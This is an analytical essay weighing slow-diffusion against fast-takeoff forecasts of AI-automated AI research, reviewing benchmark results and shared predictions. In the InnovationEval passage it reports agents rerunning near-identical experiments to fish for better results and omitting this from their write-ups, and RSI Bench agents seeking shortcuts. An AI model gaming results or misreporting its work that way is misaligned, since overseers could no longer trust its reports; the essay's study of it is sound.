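Narayanan and Kapoor have named several conditions that would change their view, but none includes a number. Narayanan discussed one of them, AI team leads, with Cotra in 2025. He has also mentioned a general-purpose assistant that works without first being adapted to each workplace, which would undercut his argument that AI has to learn much of what it needs from use in real organizations.

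Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted in 2025 that recursive self-improvement, or strong AGI within a decade, would count against their framework. In his July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan told AI researchers to take recursive self-improvement seriously but added that he was "not particularly losing sleep over it". He also argued that no milestone a company might reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. That makes the condition harder to apply, because a company's announcement that it had achieved recursive self-improvement might not overturn the framework. He expects the effects on jobs to depend on much that happens outside the lab.

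STABL has a more concrete program, in which it plans to repeat the CRUX research test regularly with better models. Its founders see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They write that they take recursive self-improvement seriously precisely because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it. If expert reviewers began accepting the agents' papers, the founders' side would have its early warning. But the founders have not said how many accepted papers that would take, or what they would then conclude about the pace of research.

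Fast-takeoff analysts have mostly given dates, so their predictions can be checked when those dates arrive. If no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed down, the November forecast will have failed. The same forecasters are urging companies to pause, and a pause would leave the forecast untested.

When Lifland explained the original 2027 date to AXRP in August, he also suggested, perhaps unintentionally, a way to test the reasoning behind it. Kokotajlo's intuition was that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so companies mainly had to train it to handle those. If AI learns to handle very long tasks and still can't do research, something else must have been missing.

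### What outside tests have found

#### Can AI make a discovery that people have made?

CRUX's reviewers rejected both papers that agents wrote from open-ended research questions. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a similar test with a numerical score. The test, InnovationEval, measures whether AI can rediscover an improvement that human researchers made but that it has not seen.

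The improvement was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each a strong existing method to start from and 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. The agents had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Its method also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for this. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments to get a better result by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out, so a person would have to check everything they reported, and human work of this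 kind limits the speedup in Amdahl's formula.

Newer models did no better than the human method, even when they probably knew about it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing results. So the agents had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Owen and Bye chose a human idea that had worked, and most don't. A typical researcher new to the problem might also have found nothing. Owen and Bye also used only one innovation. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's usefulness for developing frontier models, which may have affected its result. Owen and Bye reported that recent models did far better than models would have a year earlier.

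#### How much can AI improve on a baseline?

RSI Bench tests a wider range of work, from choosing training data to making finished models run more efficiently. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), published on December 2, reports results for 13 models on 45 tasks that about 60 AI researchers helped create. In each task, the agent receives a working solution and has up to 12 hours on an advanced chip to improve it. A hidden test then measures how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the agent has closed. For example, if the original solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed (74 − 11) / (100 − 11), or 71%, of the gap.

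The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. The agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts, much as they had in CRUX. Yi and Gosai concluded that recursive self-improvement had not arrived.

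The 29.7% can't be compared with the 15% from InnovationEval, because InnovationEval measures an agent against what people achieved, while RSI Bench measures it against perfection, which may be out of reach for anyone. Without scores for human researchers, a reader can't tell whether 29.7% is poor or excellent. The small budget may also affect the score, since ideas about pre-training are often hard to test in 12 hours on one chip. The trend is easier to interpret. GPT-6 Astra, released only about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

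#### How long a task can AI do?

METR's time horizons give fast-takeoff analysts more support for their forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models could do new, harder tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour.

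At that rate, AI would reach tasks of 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work, around September 2027. In METR's 2025 survey, superforecasters said they would change their forecasts if AI outperformed people on month-long projects. But those projects were open-ended, while a time horizon is based on tasks with clear answers and requires AI to succeed only half the time. The time horizon could therefore reach a month without meeting the superforecasters' condition.

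The same arithmetic is a problem for the 2027 forecast. Tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, are a little more than six doublings away, which at the same rate would take until about the autumn of 2028. Kokotajlo's April requirement was stricter, at 80% success. Anyone who expects a superhuman researcher in 2027 must therefore expect the doublings to speed up, or believe that such a researcher wouldn't need to be able to do year-long tasks.

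The task lengths are uncertain because METR has to estimate how long each task takes a person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months, so this error would shift forecasts by only that much. It would be a worse problem if METR's stronger human testers did the harder tasks, because that could distort the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

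METR also tried tasks that require judgment. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) recounts. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. But METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. Slow-takeoff analysts can point out that AI is still worse at judgment than at coding, and fast-takeoff analysts that its judgment is improving.

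#### Does the progress reach other work?

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models met about 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. METR based its public estimate on Anthropic's version of that index, but a faster rise in the index need not mean an equally fast rise in usefulness at work.

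*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR research note from August, looked for effects more broadly by comparing many public records of discovery from before and after January 2026. Discovery of software security flaws had sped up sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 flaws by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025, and AI had found at least 18 of the 39. Mathematics had probably sped up somewhat. But seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, showed no clear acceleration. One of them changed in October, when OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying very large matrices (tables of numbers), as Andreas Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices.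 Decades of human work had lowered its best proved upper bound to about 2.37, and the new method lowered it to 2.25.

The flat results for algorithms are awkward for fast-takeoff analysts, who expect better algorithms to drive the intelligence explosion. The METR note called this "somewhat of a puzzle" but pointed out that AI companies may be discovering better algorithms and keeping them secret. Outsiders can't check that without reports from the companies, and until they can, the public record is weak evidence for either side.

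The security data fit the slow-diffusion view rather well. The number of disclosed flaws was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to be exploiting rose by only 10%. It may be too early to judge, though, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

### How the shared forecasts are holding up

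By late 2026, a year after the joint statement, one of its forecasts had already failed. Both sides had expected that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029. In 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. OpenAI's Astra constructed a non-sofic group, answering half of a question on a list of 100 open problems. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro resolved another problem on the same list.

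For mathematics, at least, the forecast was wrong by more than two years. It may still hold for experimental sciences, which need laboratory work that a mathematical proof doesn't. A weaker defense of the forecast is that people still chose the problems, but choosing a famous problem from a list is a small part of solving it. For Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematics to the model, according to METR's note on discovery.

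Both sides made this mistake, so it doesn't show which side is right. It is a reason to expect faster progress than either side expected in 2025, but it comes from a field where answers can be checked, and the slow-diffusion side says AI is strongest in such fields.

Other shared forecasts have held up better. AI kept mastering benchmarks, as both sides predicted, and Epoch's staff found that it still failed at ordinary work. Both sides also predicted that automating part of AI research would not accelerate progress dramatically. If "dramatically" means what it does in Anthropic's policy, a doubling of the pace with AI as a plausible cause, then by METR's estimate this forecast is close to failing after one year.

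The two sides may no longer share the forecast that strong AGI probably won't exist before 2029. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will exist before 2028, and such AI is nearly the same thing as strong AGI. Someone at the top of that range can't also believe that strong AGI will probably take until 2029. Someone at the bottom could, but only if they thought 2028 added fairly little to the chance. The three fast-takeoff signatories had agreed "only barely" in 2025, so a small change in their forecasts would be enough to end this part of the agreement.

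### What each view predicts next

The table lists five observations that could separate the two views. An S marks a prediction that someone on that side has stated in substance, and an I marks one inferred from their arguments. The last column is also inferred, except for the assistant that works out of the box, which Narayanan named.

| Observation | Slow-diffusion view | Fast-takeoff view | Which way a result should move people |
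|---|---|---|---|
| Research speedup in successive reports | Rises modestly as other steps become bottlenecks (S) | Keeps rising, faster and faster (S) | Fourfold or more: toward fast takeoff. Still about two after a year or more of better models: toward slow diffusion |
| New human tasks in AI research | People keep finding work that complements AI (S) | People have less and less to do until companies prefer AI alone (S) | Staff busy with new tasks that limit the pace: toward slow diffusion. Few new tasks and faster research: toward fast takeoff |
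| Gap between internal and released models | Stays small, because models need outside use to improve (I) | Widens as companies keep their best models for research (S) | A widening gap: toward fast takeoff, unless safety testing explains it |
| Open-ended research | Lags well behind tasks with checkable answers (S) | Research taste improves along with other abilities (S) | Reviewers accept agents' papers repeatedly: toward fast takeoff. They keep rejecting papers from much better models: toward slow diffusion |
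| Carry-over to other fields | Each field needs its own experience and adaptation (S) | AI able to do all white-collar work soon follows automated research (S) | An assistant that works out of the box: toward fast takeoff. New fields still need years of adaptation: toward slow diffusion |

The speedup row depends on reports using the same method, and so far they haven't. Anthropic's August report put the speedup below a factor of two, its Opus 5.5 system card put it at 1.5 or more, and METR estimated in November that benchmark progress had sped up by a factor of about two. These numbers could reflect a real acceleration, different definitions, or both.

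A repeatable experiment would help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. METR could repeat the task with each later model and compare the results. The pilot doesn't show how fast people would have worked without AI. The task also has a clear score, so a slow-diffusion analyst would want a version with an open-ended question.

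Companies should report how far their internal models are ahead of their released ones in capability, as well as in months. Anthropic's capability index used to rise about 15 points a year and now rises about 29, according to METR figures reported in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. At those rates, a three-month delay used to leave the public about 4 points behind and now leaves it about 7 points behind, even if the release schedule hasn't changed.

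The appearance of new tasks for human researchers is probably the easiest evidence to dispute afterwards. Researchers staying busy would prove little, since they could be fully occupied even if research went ten times as fast. Narayanan encourages researchers to build skills that complement AI, such as taste and judgment, and a fast-takeoff analyst would agree that these are valuable until AI has them too. A company could make this evidence more useful by listing its researchers' tasks at the start of a year and recording how many hours they later spend on anything new. If those hours grew and the speedup stalled, the new tasks would be the bottleneck that slow-diffusion analysts predict.

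The evidence could also support each side on a different question. Suppose AI made research at one company four times as fast during 2027, but hospitals and law firms still needed years to adapt the resulting models to their work. The slow-diffusion side would have been wrong about the pace of research but right about its effects on everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that their conclusions about society would hold despite such a speedup. Fast-takeoff analysts would reply that a fourfold speedup is only a stage on the way to a fiftyfold one, and the next report on the speedup would matter more than the last.
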